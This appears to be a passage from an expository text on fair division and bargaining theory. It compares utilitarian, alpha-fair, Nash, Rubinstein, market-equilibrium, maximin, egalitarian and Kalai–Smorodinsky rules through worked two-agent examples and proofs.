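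Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, prove that under these conditions an arrangement is efficient exactly when it maximises the total. If a larger total is available, payments can spread the increase so that everyone gains. Conversely, payments between agents cancel out, so any change that benefits someone and harms nobody must raise the total. In one of their examples, three people vote on two policies. The first policy is worth 10, 10 and 0 to them, and the second 0, 0 and 15. Both policies are efficient without payments, but allowing payments makes the second inefficient, because under the first policy the first two voters could each pay the third 8, leaving all three better off than under the second.

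With payments, the frontier between A and B becomes u_A + u_B = 4. This frontier is symmetric, so every positive α selects (2, 2), as does Nash bargaining with both fallbacks at zero. Fairness no longer reduces total utility. But every possible payment gives the same total, so a planner who cares only about the total (α = 0) needs another principle to decide what A should pay.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online post, proposes dividing the surplus equally. In its example, Alice and Bob are dividing 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without payments, Nash bargaining gives them 50 tokens each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob instead takes all the tokens and pays Alice half the proceeds, he still gets $500 million, and so does Alice. One commenter complained that this gives Bob no credit for his better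 exchange rate. The author replied that the difference was a matter of luck and that there is no surplus unless both parties agree. The author added that if Bob had spent money to get the better rate, he should recover that cost before they share the rest.

The argument has strict conditions, which Kaneko and Wooders set out. The value of money to an agent must not depend on how much the agent already has, so the payments should be small compared with the agents' incomes. The agents must also be able to afford the payments, and the rules must allow them, which voting rules often do not. Finally, A must actually pay B. If A takes the whole resource and keeps all 4 units, B is worse off than under the equal split, even though the total is larger.

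### When A cannot pay

In many of the cases that Bertsimas and colleagues discuss, there is no way to compensate those who receive less. A patient who receives a kidney cannot give some of the extra years of life to the patient who did not. Maximising the total then leaves A with 4 and B with nothing. A would still get everything even if A made only 1.01 units of utility from each unit of resource and B made 1. In their introduction to the 1982 collection, Sen and Williams object that a utilitarian takes no more interest in separate persons than an analyst of national petrol consumption takes in separate petrol tanks.

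The usual reply is that this example is unrealistic because most resources have diminishing returns. The first meal of the day does a person more good than the fifth. Suppose that A gets utility 4√x from an amount x of the resource, and B gets √x. As each receives more, A's utility rises at the rate 2/√x_A and B's at the rate 1/(2√x_B). Total utility is highest when these rates are equal, so x_A must be 16 times x_B. A therefore gets 16/17 of the resource and B gets 1/17, with utilities of about 3.88 and 0.24.

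B now gets some of the resource, because the first small amount is extremely valuable to B. But diminishing returns help a much less productive agent only a little, and B's share is about 6%. Setting α = 1 would again give each agent half, for utilities of about 2.83 and 0.71. Someone who objected to (4, 0) because B's low productivity is bad luck will probably also object to B getting only 6%.

### Diminishing returns and inequality aversion

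The square roots in this example describe how much each agent benefits from more of the resource, whereas alpha describes the planner's attitude to inequality. Both make the planner's score rise more slowly as an agent's share grows. If the agents' utilities were 16x and x, with no diminishing returns, a planner with α = 0.5 would also give A 16/17 of the resource, so an observer who saw only the division couldn't tell whether it came from the agents' utilities or the planner's aversion to inequality.

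This leads to the objection that a positive alpha counts diminishing returns twice. Suppose that both agents have the utility √x and that A holds four times as much of the resource as B. A little more of the resource adds twice as much to B's utility as it would to A's, and a planner who maximises total utility already takes this into account. Another planner applies α = 0.5 to the utilities because extra resources matter less to those who have plenty, but the square root already reflects this. The same small amount now counts about 2.8 times as much if it goes to B as it would if it went to A.

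The charge is fair against that planner but fails against a prioritarian, who thinks that a given improvement in well-being matters more in itself when it goes to someone badly off. For a prioritarian, the square root gives the size of B's improvement, and alpha determines how much that improvement counts. The charge is also weaker when the planner applies the formula to incomes, as Atkinson did, because no earlier step has allowed for diminishing returns. Alpha may then reflect both diminishing returns and priority for the badly off, and a planner who later replaces incomes with utilities should lower it.

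### Sen's objection

Amartya Sen's objection to Harsanyi is also that the utilities may be a curved function of well-being. *Lessons from economics* distinguishes two meanings of "utility" that economists often conflate: a person's well-being, and a function that represents the person's preferences. Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities of the second kind, derived from rankings of gambles, whereas utilitarianism adds up well-being. Sen argued that the theorem shows only how to represent the planner's ranking, not that the planner should maximise total well-being.

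Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that the theorem alone doesn't lead to utilitarianism, and the running example shows why. Suppose that the figures for A and B measure well-being, and that for each agent 1 unit for certain is as good as an even chance of 4 or nothing. The square root of well-being is a utility that fits this attitude to risk. With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner then maximises the sum of the square roots, which is the alpha-fair rule with α = 0.5. The division is (3.2, 0.2) instead of (4, 0). The planner's aversion to inequality therefore depends on how cautious one should be about one's own well-being, and the premises lead to α = 0 only if one should not be cautious at all.

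Harsanyi denied that utilities derived from gambles merely record a taste for gambling. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, the prize must matter at least a thousand times as much to them as the $5, perhaps because they need a deposit for a car. This is good reason to think such utilities contain information about what matters to people. It doesn't show that the utilities are proportional to well-being, since the same purchase could reflect an unusual willingness to take risks.

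A utilitarian could close the gap by arguing that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend this indirectly, arguing that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality seems a less arbitrary shared attitude than any particular degree of caution. Neutrality still looks implausible at first, because it makes an even chance of doubling or losing all one's well-being as good as keeping it. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options by the sum of individual utilities. They prove that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank social states by a weighted version of that sum. This connects the theorem to a total defined without gambles, although the weights may still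 be unequal.

Sen's objection assumes that well-being has its own scale, which the utilities might not match. Greaves questions this assumption, arguing that before decision theory the word "well-being" was probably indeterminate between several scales, much as "twice the size" could refer to a box's height or its volume. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale given by gambles. Other scales also rest on assumptions. One method equates a life in moderate health with a shorter life in good health, which assumes that well-being adds up over the years. Another asks how many people's small benefits would equal one person's large benefit, which assumes that benefits to different people add up. If Greaves is right, a call for a positive alpha on well-being makes no sense until one has said how to measure well-being, and on the scale Harsanyi chose, his premises rule out a positive alpha.

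## The case for proportional fairness and the Nash bargaining solution

Nash, like Harsanyi, measured utility by choices among gambles, but his premises lead to a product of utilities rather than a sum. In his problem, two people can benefit by cooperating, and neither can affect the other's well-being without consent. He assumes that both are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences.

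Nash meant his solution to predict what such people would agree on. Kıbrıs notes that it can also serve as a recommendation, like one an arbitrator might make, and that an axiom need not suit every application. Some of the arguments below support Nash's rule much better as a prediction than as a standard of fairness.

### The four axioms

Efficiency, the least controversial axiom, means that the agents will not settle on a division if another would make both better off. Symmetry requires that the agents get equal utilities if swapping them leaves the feasible set unchanged. Nash took symmetry to express their equal bargaining skill.

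Under the third axiom, the allocation does not depend on the units in which each agent's utility is measured. Nash built this into his choice of utility functions rather than listing it as a separate axiom. He also set each agent's utility to zero at the disagreement point, so each agent's utility equals its gain.

The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if the agents would choose one division from a set, they still choose it when some of the other divisions become unavailable.

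The first three axioms are enough to determine the solution for A and B. Dividing A's utility by 4 turns the frontier into a line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is symmetric. Symmetry and efficiency then give each agent 0.5, and converting A's utility back to its original units gives (2, 0.5). The fourth axiom is needed only when no change of units makes the feasible set symmetric.

### Why only the product satisfies them

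In the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a more cautious candidate country, a tariff of t gives the Union a payoff of 1 − t and the candidate √t. The product of these payoffs is highest at a tariff of one third, where the Union gets about 0.67 and the candidate 0.58. Nash proved that any rule satisfying the four axioms must give this outcome.

Dividing each side's utility by its value at the point with the highest product of utilities moves that point to (1, 1). This multiplies every product by the same number, so (1, 1) still has the highest product, which is now 1.

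No feasible point can then have a total above 2. Suppose there were one, and call it (1 + p, 1 + q), with p + q greater than zero. Because the feasible set is convex, the agents could move any fraction s of the way towards it from (1, 1). The product would become

(1 + sp)(1 + sq) = 1 + s(p + q) + s²pq

When s is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product is greater than 1. But 1 is the highest product, so this is impossible. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u_1 + u_2 = 2 and touches it at (1, 1). In the tariff example, the rescaled total is 1.5 at a tariff of zero, 2 at one third, 1.97 at one half and 1.73 at a tariff of 1.

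The triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains the feasible set. It is symmetric, so its solution must give the agents equal utilities, and its only efficient point with equal utilities is (1, 1). Since (1, 1) also belongs to the smaller feasible set, independence of irrelevant alternatives makes it the solution there too. Converting back to the original units gives the tariff of one third.

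The proof also shows that, in the rescaled units, the solution (1, 1) gives both agents the same gain and maximizes their total gain. This makes it more attractive, since an egalitarian and a utilitarian who both accepted those units would agree on it. However, the units come from the shape of the feasible set, so one of A's units may not do as much for A's well-being as one of B's does for B.

Each axiom excludes rules that the others allow. A rule that always chose disagreement would satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Maximising total utility satisfies efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the outcome depends on the units used to measure each agent's utility. Without symmetry, a rule could give one agent more influence than the other.

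### The link with alpha = 1

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so when both fallbacks are zero, the division with the highest product of gains also has the highest sum of log u. This is the alpha-fair allocation at α = 1. If the fallbacks are not zero, the two rules usually give different divisions, because Nash's rule multiplies gains while alpha-fairness counts each agent's whole utility. Applying the α = 1 formula to the gains instead gives the Nash division.

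At α = 1, Mo and Walrand's test adds up percentage changes, and it follows directly from the product. Let u be the feasible division with the highest product and v any other. If the agents move a small fraction s of the way from u to v, agent i's utility is multiplied by 1 + s(v_i − u_i)/u_i. For small s, the product of these factors is about 1 plus s times the sum of the proportional changes. The product cannot rise, so

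Σ (v_i − u_i)/u_i ≤ 0

Conversely, if u passes this test, the ratios v_i/u_i average at most 1. Their geometric mean cannot exceed their ordinary average, so their product is also at most 1, and v cannot have a higher product than u.

Here is the test applied to some moves from (2, 0.5):

| Move to | Change for A | Change for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | +100% | −100% | 0 |
| (3, 0.25) | +50% | −50% | 0 |
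| (0.8, 0.8) | −60% | +60% | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | −25% | 0 | −25% |

For a move from (2, 0.5), the percentage changes in the two utilities sum to zero at every point on the frontier and to a negative number at every point below it. From any other division, some move makes the sum positive. Moving from (0.8, 0.8) to (2, 0.5), for example, raises A's utility by 150% and lowers B's by only 37.5%.

An advantage of percentages is that they do not depend on units. For this reason, *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) objects to the common description of Nash's rule as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. It argues that a trade-off assumes one agent's utility can be compared with another's, whereas Nash's rule compares each agent's utility only with that agent's own starting point. This is true of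 each percentage separately, but adding the percentages still treats a 1% gain for A as exactly offsetting a 1% loss for B, and someone who thinks B's losses are more serious has no reason to accept that.

If the feasible set is not convex, there may be no division that passes the test. Suppose that only (3, 1) and (1, 2) are available. In moving from the first to the second, A loses 67% and B gains 100%, a sum of +33%. Moving back gives a sum of +150%. Neither division is therefore proportionally fair, although (3, 1) has the higher product. Nash's proof also fails here, because the agents cannot move part of the way from one point to the other.

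### Bargaining by alternating offers

Nash also looked for a model of the negotiation that would lead to the same result. In his 1953 version, both agents state their demands simultaneously. They get what they ask for if the demands are compatible, and their disagreement utilities if not. These rules alone don't single out one outcome. If B demands 0.2, A can do no better than demand 3.2, and the same reasoning supports any other point on the frontier.

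Nash therefore made the agents slightly unsure where the frontier lies. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the argument. Each agent raises its demand until asking for 1% more would reduce the chance of agreement by 1%. If that chance depends on how much of the resource A and B demand in total, then 1% of A's demand must use as much of the resource as 1% of B's. So they demand equal amounts of the resource, and as the uncertainty disappears their demands approach (2, 0.5).

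Real negotiators usually take turns, as do the agents in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model. One agent proposes a division, and the other either accepts or waits a round and makes a counter-offer. There is no limit on the number of rounds, but each round of delay multiplies the value of any share by δ, a number between 0 and 1. The model also assumes that agents ignore threats that the other would not want to carry out.

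Let x be the share that an agent can secure when it is that agent's turn to propose. The responder could refuse, become the proposer and secure x one round later, which is worth δx today. The proposer therefore offers exactly δx and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ)

| δ | Proposer's share | Utilities if A proposes first | Utilities if B proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | (2.67, 0.33) | (1.33, 0.67) |
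| 0.9 | 0.526 | (2.11, 0.47) | (1.89, 0.53) |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | (2.01, 0.50) | (1.99, 0.50) |

Going first is an advantage because the responder has to wait to make a counter-offer. As the delay between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and the advantage disappears, so each agent gets half of the resource. A's higher productivity makes no difference because it multiplies A's present and future payoffs by the same factor. Nash had to assume that the units of utility do not matter, but here this follows from how the agents behave.

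Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that there is no other outcome. Suppose the proposer's share could be anything from m to M. A responder will always accept slightly more than δM, so the proposer gets at least 1 − δM. A responder will never accept less than δm, so the proposer gets at most 1 − δm. The gap M − m is therefore no larger than δ(M − m), and since δ is less than 1, the gap must be zero.

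The result also holds when the frontier curves, under fairly mild conditions. Each player offers the other δ times what the other would take as proposer, so if A proposes the utilities (a, b), B proposes (δa, b/δ) on its turn. Both proposals have the same product of utilities, ab, so they lie on opposite sides of the point on the frontier where that product is highest. Both approach that point as δ approaches 1.

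The risk that talks will break down can also give agents a reason to settle, even if they are not impatient. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares Rubinstein's model with one in which the agents are in no hurry, but every refusal carries some risk of ending the talks. As this risk becomes negligible, the outcome again approaches Nash's solution. The utilities have to match the reason for settling, so they describe attitudes to delay in Rubinstein's model and attitudes to risk in the other, which is closer to what Nash originally intended.

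Some changes to the model alter the result. Binmore and colleagues describe a version in which each round of delay costs each agent a fixed sum. The first proposer takes everything if its cost is lower than the other agent's, but gets only an amount equal to the other agent's cost if its own is higher. Any division can be an equilibrium when there are three agents and δ is at least one half, or when two agents divide a dollar into whole cents and δ is above 0.99. The argument is therefore strongest for two agents who share something finely divisible and whose costs of delay grow with what is at stake.

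Binmore and colleagues also warn that the theory is only marginally relevant to what a just agreement would be. Patience and a tolerance for risk help in negotiations, but they do not obviously entitle anyone to a larger share. The models do show that if a planner imposes (2, 0.5), neither agent has a reason to prefer open bargaining on equal terms.

### Markets with equal budgets

Another argument starts with a planner who gives all agents equal purchasing power, in the form of tokens that can buy only the goods to be shared. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) defines a Fisher market equilibrium by two main conditions: every agent buys the best bundle it can afford at the going prices, and every good with a positive price sells out. If A and B have one token each, the whole resource costs two tokens and each buys half.

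The idea is more useful with several goods. Jones and Smith, who share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, could receive 12 tokens each. If each fruit costs one token, Jones, who gets no vitamin from avocados, buys all the grapefruit, and Smith buys all the avocados. Jones then gets 1,200 milligrams of the vitamin and Smith gets 600, and the product of these amounts is 720,000. If each got 800 milligrams, the product would be only 640,000.

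Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved in 1959 that such a market maximises the product of utilities if the agents have equal budgets and linear utilities. The percentage test shows why. If each agent has b tokens, an agent who reaches utility u gets u/b per token. *Computing large market equilibria using abstractions* (2019) describes the agent as getting equal "bang per buck" from every good it buys. No other bundle offers more per token, so a bundle that costs c tokens gives a utility v of at most cu/b, and v/u is at most c/b. Any other division of the same goods among the n agents costs at most nb tokens in total, so the ratios v/u add up to at most n, and the percentage changes add up to zero or less.

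*Matching Markets* (2021) states that the equilibrium prices and utilities are unique, even if several allocations produce them. It also gives an intuitive reason for using the product. Multiplying all of a buyer's valuations by 10 doesn't change what the buyer would purchase, so a formula that describes the market cannot depend on that scaling.

Equal budgets are an appealing standard of fairness because each agent could have bought what the other bought, so neither prefers the other's bundle. When A and B share a single resource, only an equal split leaves neither preferring the other's share. At α = 2, for example, A gets a third of the resource and would prefer B's two-thirds.

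But B might answer that equal tokens are worth less to someone who can do less with what they buy. Most of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents seem to have agreed when the recipients needed the fruit for its vitamin, but far fewer did when the fruit was for enjoyment. Equal purchasing power is a more convincing way to respect different tastes than to meet different needs.

The match between markets and the Nash product also depends on how utility grows. Eisenberg extended the result to utilities that double whenever the whole bundle doubles, as *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019) explains. The match can fail when only one agent has diminishing returns. If A gets utility x from an amount x and B gets √x, agents with equal budgets still buy half of the resource each, but B's diminishing returns mean that the Nash product is highest when A gets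 two-thirds.

### Prices in networks

Kelly and colleagues used prices to control traffic on a network. Each user pays a fixed amount w per unit of time and receives a transmission rate equal to w divided by the price of the route. The price of a route is the sum of the prices of its links, which depend on how congested they are. A connection adjusts its rate using only w and its current charge. It raises the rate steadily, by an amount that depends on w, and lowers it in proportion to the charge. The rate stops changing when the charge equals w.

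In the earlier example, a long connection crosses four links, each of which also carries a short connection. Here every user pays 1 and each link has a capacity of 1. If each link's price is q per unit of capacity, the long connection gets 1/(4q) and each short one gets 1/q. Together they fill a link when q is 1.25, so the long connection gets 0.2 and each short one gets 0.8, which is the proportionally fair allocation.

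Kelly and colleagues proved that rates controlled in this way settle at an optimum, by finding a single quantity for the whole network that improves until the rates stop changing. The scheme generalises the simple methods already in use, in which computers gradually increase their rates and cut them sharply when the network is congested. This is a practical argument for α = 1, because the users can reach the allocation without anyone collecting information about all of them.

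If users pay different sums, Princeton University's *Lecture 15* describes the result as proportionally fair "per unit charge". Each percentage change counts in proportion to what the user pays, so a user who pays 3 has the same weight as three users who pay 1 for the same route. With real money, this gives rich users a larger share. Elokda and colleagues cite the long resistance to such charges. The economist William Vickrey proposed congestion pricing for New York's subway in 1952, but a charge for driving into Manhattan began only in 2025, at a peak of $9 instead of the $15 first planned. Elokda and colleagues recommend tokens that users cannot trade or buy, so that differences in wealth would not affect the shares.

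### Bargaining weights

Payments and budgets are two ways for agents to have unequal influence. The general version of Nash's rule maximises

(gain of A)^p × (gain of B)^(1−p)

where p is A's bargaining weight, between 0 and 1. Kıbrıs explains that these weighted rules are the ones that remain if symmetry is dropped and the other axioms are kept. For A and B, the amount of the resource that A receives is simply p.

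In a market, the weights are the agents' budgets, as in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024). In Rubinstein's model, they depend on the agents' patience. If A discounts the future at 5% a year and B at 10%, then A's weight is twice B's when the delays between offers are very short, so A gets two-thirds of the resource and the utilities are about (2.67, 0.33). A planner can also choose the weights. Elokda and colleagues suggest, for example, that emergency care workers might have a greater right than other drivers to use a fast lane.

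The weights make the rule more flexible but also easier to misuse. Every division on the frontier that gives both agents something is the weighted solution for some value of p, so saying that A got more because A had more bargaining power explains nothing without separate evidence of that power.

Even patience doesn't determine the weights uniquely. Suppose A values an amount x after t years at xδ^t. Squaring this gives x²δ^(2t), which ranks all amounts and dates in the same order. With the squared utility, A's discount rate is 10%, the same as B's, so the weights are equal. But the quantity to maximise is now x²(1 − x), which again gives A two-thirds. Binmore and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of utilities can always make the weights equal in this way. Whether A is the stronger bargainer or merely has different utilities is therefore partly a matter of description.

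### What the agents gave up

Most criticism of Nash's axioms concerns the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose that B can use at most half of the resource. The frontier now runs from (4, 0) to (2, 0.5), and since (2, 0.5) is still available, it remains the solution. Before the limit, each agent received half of its largest possible gain. Now B receives all of its largest possible gain, while A still receives half. A could reasonably complain that B used to give something up in return for A's concession and no longer does. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the axiom and derived a rule that gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

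Nash defended the axiom by imagining an agreement made in advance. If A and B would settle on (2, 0.5) when every division was open to them, they should be willing to promise not to consider some of the others. The result should then be the same as if those divisions had never existed. This is persuasive if the ruled-out divisions had no influence on the original settlement, but the critics think they did. If B's claim to half of the resource rested partly on the possibility of having all of it, the claim is weaker once that possibility is gone.

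A better defence is that the axiom follows from choosing by any fixed ranking of divisions. If (2, 0.5) has the highest score in a large set, it must also have the highest score in any subset that contains it. Every alpha-fair rule chooses this way, as long as only one division has the highest score. The objection therefore applies as much to maximising total utility as to Nash's rule, and anyone who accepts it must reject the idea that divisions can be ranked without knowing what else was possible.

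Defenders may add that a rule which takes account of unchosen options gives agents a reason to exaggerate them. But agents can also gain by lying under Nash's rule. Kıbrıs shows that in the tariff negotiation, the candidate country can raise the tariff from one third to one half by pretending to be risk-neutral.

The model of alternating offers can also lead to Nash's solution, without the axiom. Each proposal only has to match what the other agent could get in the next round. When δ is close to 1, the proposals are close together, and the calculation does not include B's lost chance of having the whole resource.

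Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, derive Nash's solution from the psychological law that people notice a change only if it exceeds a certain fraction of the starting level. Suppose this fraction is 1% for both agents. At (1.6, 0.6), if A gains 1%, B loses only 0.67% and will not notice. At (2.4, 0.4), if A gains 1%, B loses 1.5% and will object. The balance is at (2, 0.5), where B loses 1% if A gains 1%. An agent who notices smaller changes than the other has a larger bargaining weight. The evidence for Weber's law comes mainly from the perception of things such as weight, loudness and time, so its application to bargaining is speculative, and the derivation leads to Nash's solution only when the fractions are small.

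Both derivations explain why bargainers might ignore opportunities far from the likely settlement. They are a good reply to someone who doubts that the axiom describes negotiations. But an arbitrator who believes a fair settlement depends on how much each side has conceded could accept both models and still reject the axiom.

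## The case for putting the worst-off agent first

At the Nash bargaining solution, (2, 0.5), B has a quarter of A's utility. A planner with α = 1 stops there because raising B's utility further would lower A's by at least as large a percentage. Under the max-min rule, A's loss doesn't matter as long as A remains better off than B, so the planner keeps giving B more of the resource until both have a utility of 0.8.

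### Rawls's argument

Bertsimas and colleagues trace this rule, called maximin, to the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position, talents or aims they would have. Harsanyi had proposed a similar test, but his chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and so maximises average utility. Rawls thought the choosers would have no sound basis for assigning chances, so they would compare the worst position in each possible society and pick the society where that position is best. The lowest utility is 0 at (4, 0), 0.5 at the equal split and 0.8 at (0.8, 0.8), so maximin selects (0.8, 0.8).

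Rawls thought maximin reasonable only when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. A choice that puts basic liberties at risk fits this description, but the division between A and B may not. A chooser who knows that there is one A and one B has good reason to treat the two positions as equally likely, and might value 2 units much more than 0.8. The argument is more convincing if B needs about 0.8 to survive, because no gain for A could then make up for the risk of being B.

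Harsanyi replied in 1975 that anyone who lived by maximin could never cross a street, since a car might hit them. Even with α = 10, a chooser using the alpha-fair formula would value an equal chance of 2 or 0.5 at 0.54. Under maximin the gamble is worth only 0.5, because only the worse outcome counts.

Rawls also argues that nobody deserves their natural talents, so people with more talent should profit from it only in ways that also help those with less. This argument does not depend on attitudes to risk. Suppose A's productivity is a matter of luck. If A made only 1 unit of utility per unit of resource, as B does, each agent would have 0.5 under both max-min and Nash's rule. With A's higher productivity, max-min raises both agents to 0.8. Nash's rule raises A to 2 and leaves B at 0.5, so A keeps the whole benefit of the luck. This will not trouble someone who thinks A earned the higher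 productivity, perhaps through years of training.

### From primary goods to utilities

Rawls measured how well off people are by their "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. He meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society, and gave equal liberties and fair opportunity precedence over it. Planners who use it to divide utilities in a hospital or a network are adapting it. This affects the division, because B gets four-fifths of the resource only if the planner measures how well off people are by their utility.

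Counting utility is easier to defend when the agents need a resource for the same purpose but some need more of it than others, as when Jones and Smith wanted the fruit for its vitamin. Under max-min, the planner can also answer complaints. If A asks for more than 0.8, the planner can reply that B would have to give something up and would end up with less than A. At (2, 0.5), the planner can't give B the same reply, because B's gain would come from A, who already has more.

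### Filling from the bottom

Maximising the lowest utility can leave a tie. If B can use at most 0.6 of the resource, the lowest utility is 0.6 at every point from (0.6, 0.6) to (1.6, 0.6), so a planner who considers only the lowest utility has no reason to give A the extra unit. Sen proposed breaking such ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on. Rawls accepted this, though he doubted that it would often matter in practice. Economists call this refinement leximin because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

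A simple filling procedure finds the division:

1. Start all agents at zero and raise their utilities together.
2. When an agent can rise no further, freeze it at its current level.
3. Keep raising the others together until every agent has stopped.

With the cap on B, both agents' utilities rise together to 0.6. A then uses 0.15 of the resource and B uses 0.6. B's utility can't rise further, so the remaining 0.25 goes to A and raises A's utility by 1. The procedure ends at (1.6, 0.6).

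In the earlier network of four links, the rates of the long connection and the four short ones rise together and stop at half a link's capacity. If three of the links had twice the capacity, the long connection would still stop at 0.5, as would the short connection on the smaller link. The other three short connections would continue to 1.5, because lowering their rates could not raise the long connection's rate.

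The procedure works because the feasible set is convex. Suppose the common level is as high as possible, but each agent could still rise above it in some division that left nobody else below it. The average of those divisions would put every agent above the common level, which is a contradiction, so at least one agent cannot rise further. This can fail if the set is not convex. For example, if two agents can have (3, 1), (1, 3) or anything below one of these pairs, the highest common level is 1. Either agent could then rise to 3, but not both, and leximin ranks the two pairs equally.

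### Equal gains and equal fractions

Two bargaining solutions resemble max-min and are easy to confuse. Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) introduced a family of solutions that keep the agents' gains in a fixed ratio. When that ratio is one to one, this is the egalitarian solution, which gives all agents the largest equal gain possible over the disagreement point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain. According to Roth's *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, Howard Raiffa had already suggested it in 1953 as a method for an impartial arbiter.

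The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide when the agents' largest possible gains are equal. In the tariff negotiation with the cautious candidate country, each side can get at most 1, and Kıbrıs finds that both solutions set the tariff at 0.38, which gives each side 0.62. They give different tariffs when those largest gains differ. If both sides are neutral about risk and the European Union's payoff is 2(1 − t), the egalitarian solution sets the tariff at two-thirds, while Kalai–Smorodinsky leaves it at one half.

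For A and B, the largest possible gains are 4 and 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent half of its maximum, which is (2, 0.5), the same as Nash's. The cap on B separates all the rules:

| Rule | No cap | B can use at most 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (2, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.375) |
| Egalitarian | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| Max-min with leximin | (0.8, 0.8) | (1.6, 0.6) |

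Nash's solution does not change, so it now gives B five-sixths of its maximum gain and A only half. Equalising the fractions means giving each agent the same fraction k of its maximum gain, so u_A = 4k and u_B = 0.6k. The frontier equation becomes k + 0.6k = 1, so k is 0.625 and the utilities are (2.5, 0.375).

This is an odd result for anyone concerned about the worst-off agent. B was already worse off than A, and it loses a quarter of its utility because it can use less of the resource than before, even though it could still use the half it had. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives priority to the agent furthest from its own potential, but an agent with little potential can be close to it and still be very badly off.

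A very high alpha can lead to either the egalitarian or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, depending on how the planner scales the utilities. With raw utilities and fallbacks of zero, the limit is the max-min allocation, which is also the egalitarian solution unless equality would waste something, as it does with the cap. To reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two agents, the planner must first divide each agent's utility by its maximum. Bertsimas and colleagues identify the limit with Kalai–Smorodinsky, and their main theorem assumes equal maxima, on the grounds that analysts commonly normalise utilities to make comparisons meaningful. Rachmilevitch states in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that the limit is Kalai–Smorodinsky on normalised problems and egalitarian on others.

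Scaling can reverse the effect of raising α. On raw utilities in the capped example, a higher α moves resource from A to B. With both maxima set to 1, A looks worse off than B, so a higher α moves resource from B to A. In the original units, the resulting α-fair division is (2, 0.5) at α = 1 and about (2.25, 0.44) at α = 2, and it approaches (2.5, 0.375) as α grows.

Scaling is also inappropriate for some resources because their absolute amounts are meaningful in themselves. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives the examples of years of healthy life after a transplant, minutes of airline delay, and a firm's profits. Dividing a patient's expected years by the most that patient could gain would count one year out of a possible two the same as ten out of a possible twenty.

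### When the feasible set grows

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that an agent can lose under Nash's rule when its opportunities improve. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have fallbacks of zero and the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). The set is symmetric, so Nash's rule gives each agent 0.75. Now suppose the set grows to have corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1). For any positive utility agent 1 might get, agent 2 can now get more than before, yet Nash's rule picks (1, 0.7) and agent 2's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

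The upper edge of the new set is u_2 = 1 − 0.3u_1. The product u_1(1 − 0.3u_1) increases up to u_1 = 1, so the Nash solution is (1, 0.7), and agent 2 falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Each agent's maximum utility is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the point on the edge with equal utilities. Solving u = 1 − 0.3u gives about 0.77 each, so both agents gain.

Most alpha-fair rules have the same defect. The division is (1, 0.7) at every alpha up to about 3.4, and agent 2 gets less than 0.75 at every alpha below about 11.4.

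Kalai and Smorodinsky therefore replaced Nash's independence axiom with individual monotonicity, which requires that an agent not lose utility when the feasible set grows and the other agent's largest possible utility stays the same. Only their solution satisfies this axiom together with efficiency, symmetry and indifference to units. The enlarged set shows why. It contains a smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.77, 0.77) and (0, 1), which is symmetric, so any rule that meets the axioms must choose (0.77, 0.77) there. Expanding to the enlarged set changes neither agent's maximum, so neither may lose utility. No other point in the enlarged set gives both agents at least 0.77, so the rule must choose (0.77, 0.77) there too.

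A defender of Nash's rule can reply that agent 1's opportunities improved much more than agent 2's. Moving from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises agent 1's utility by 30% and lowers agent 2's by 9%. Rachmilevitch (2019) proves in *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* that, with two agents, if the feasible set grows and the lower utility falls under Nash's rule, total utility must rise. Here it rises from 1.5 to 1.7. The result also holds for any rule that maximises a symmetric, strictly concave score, but it fails for three or more agents.

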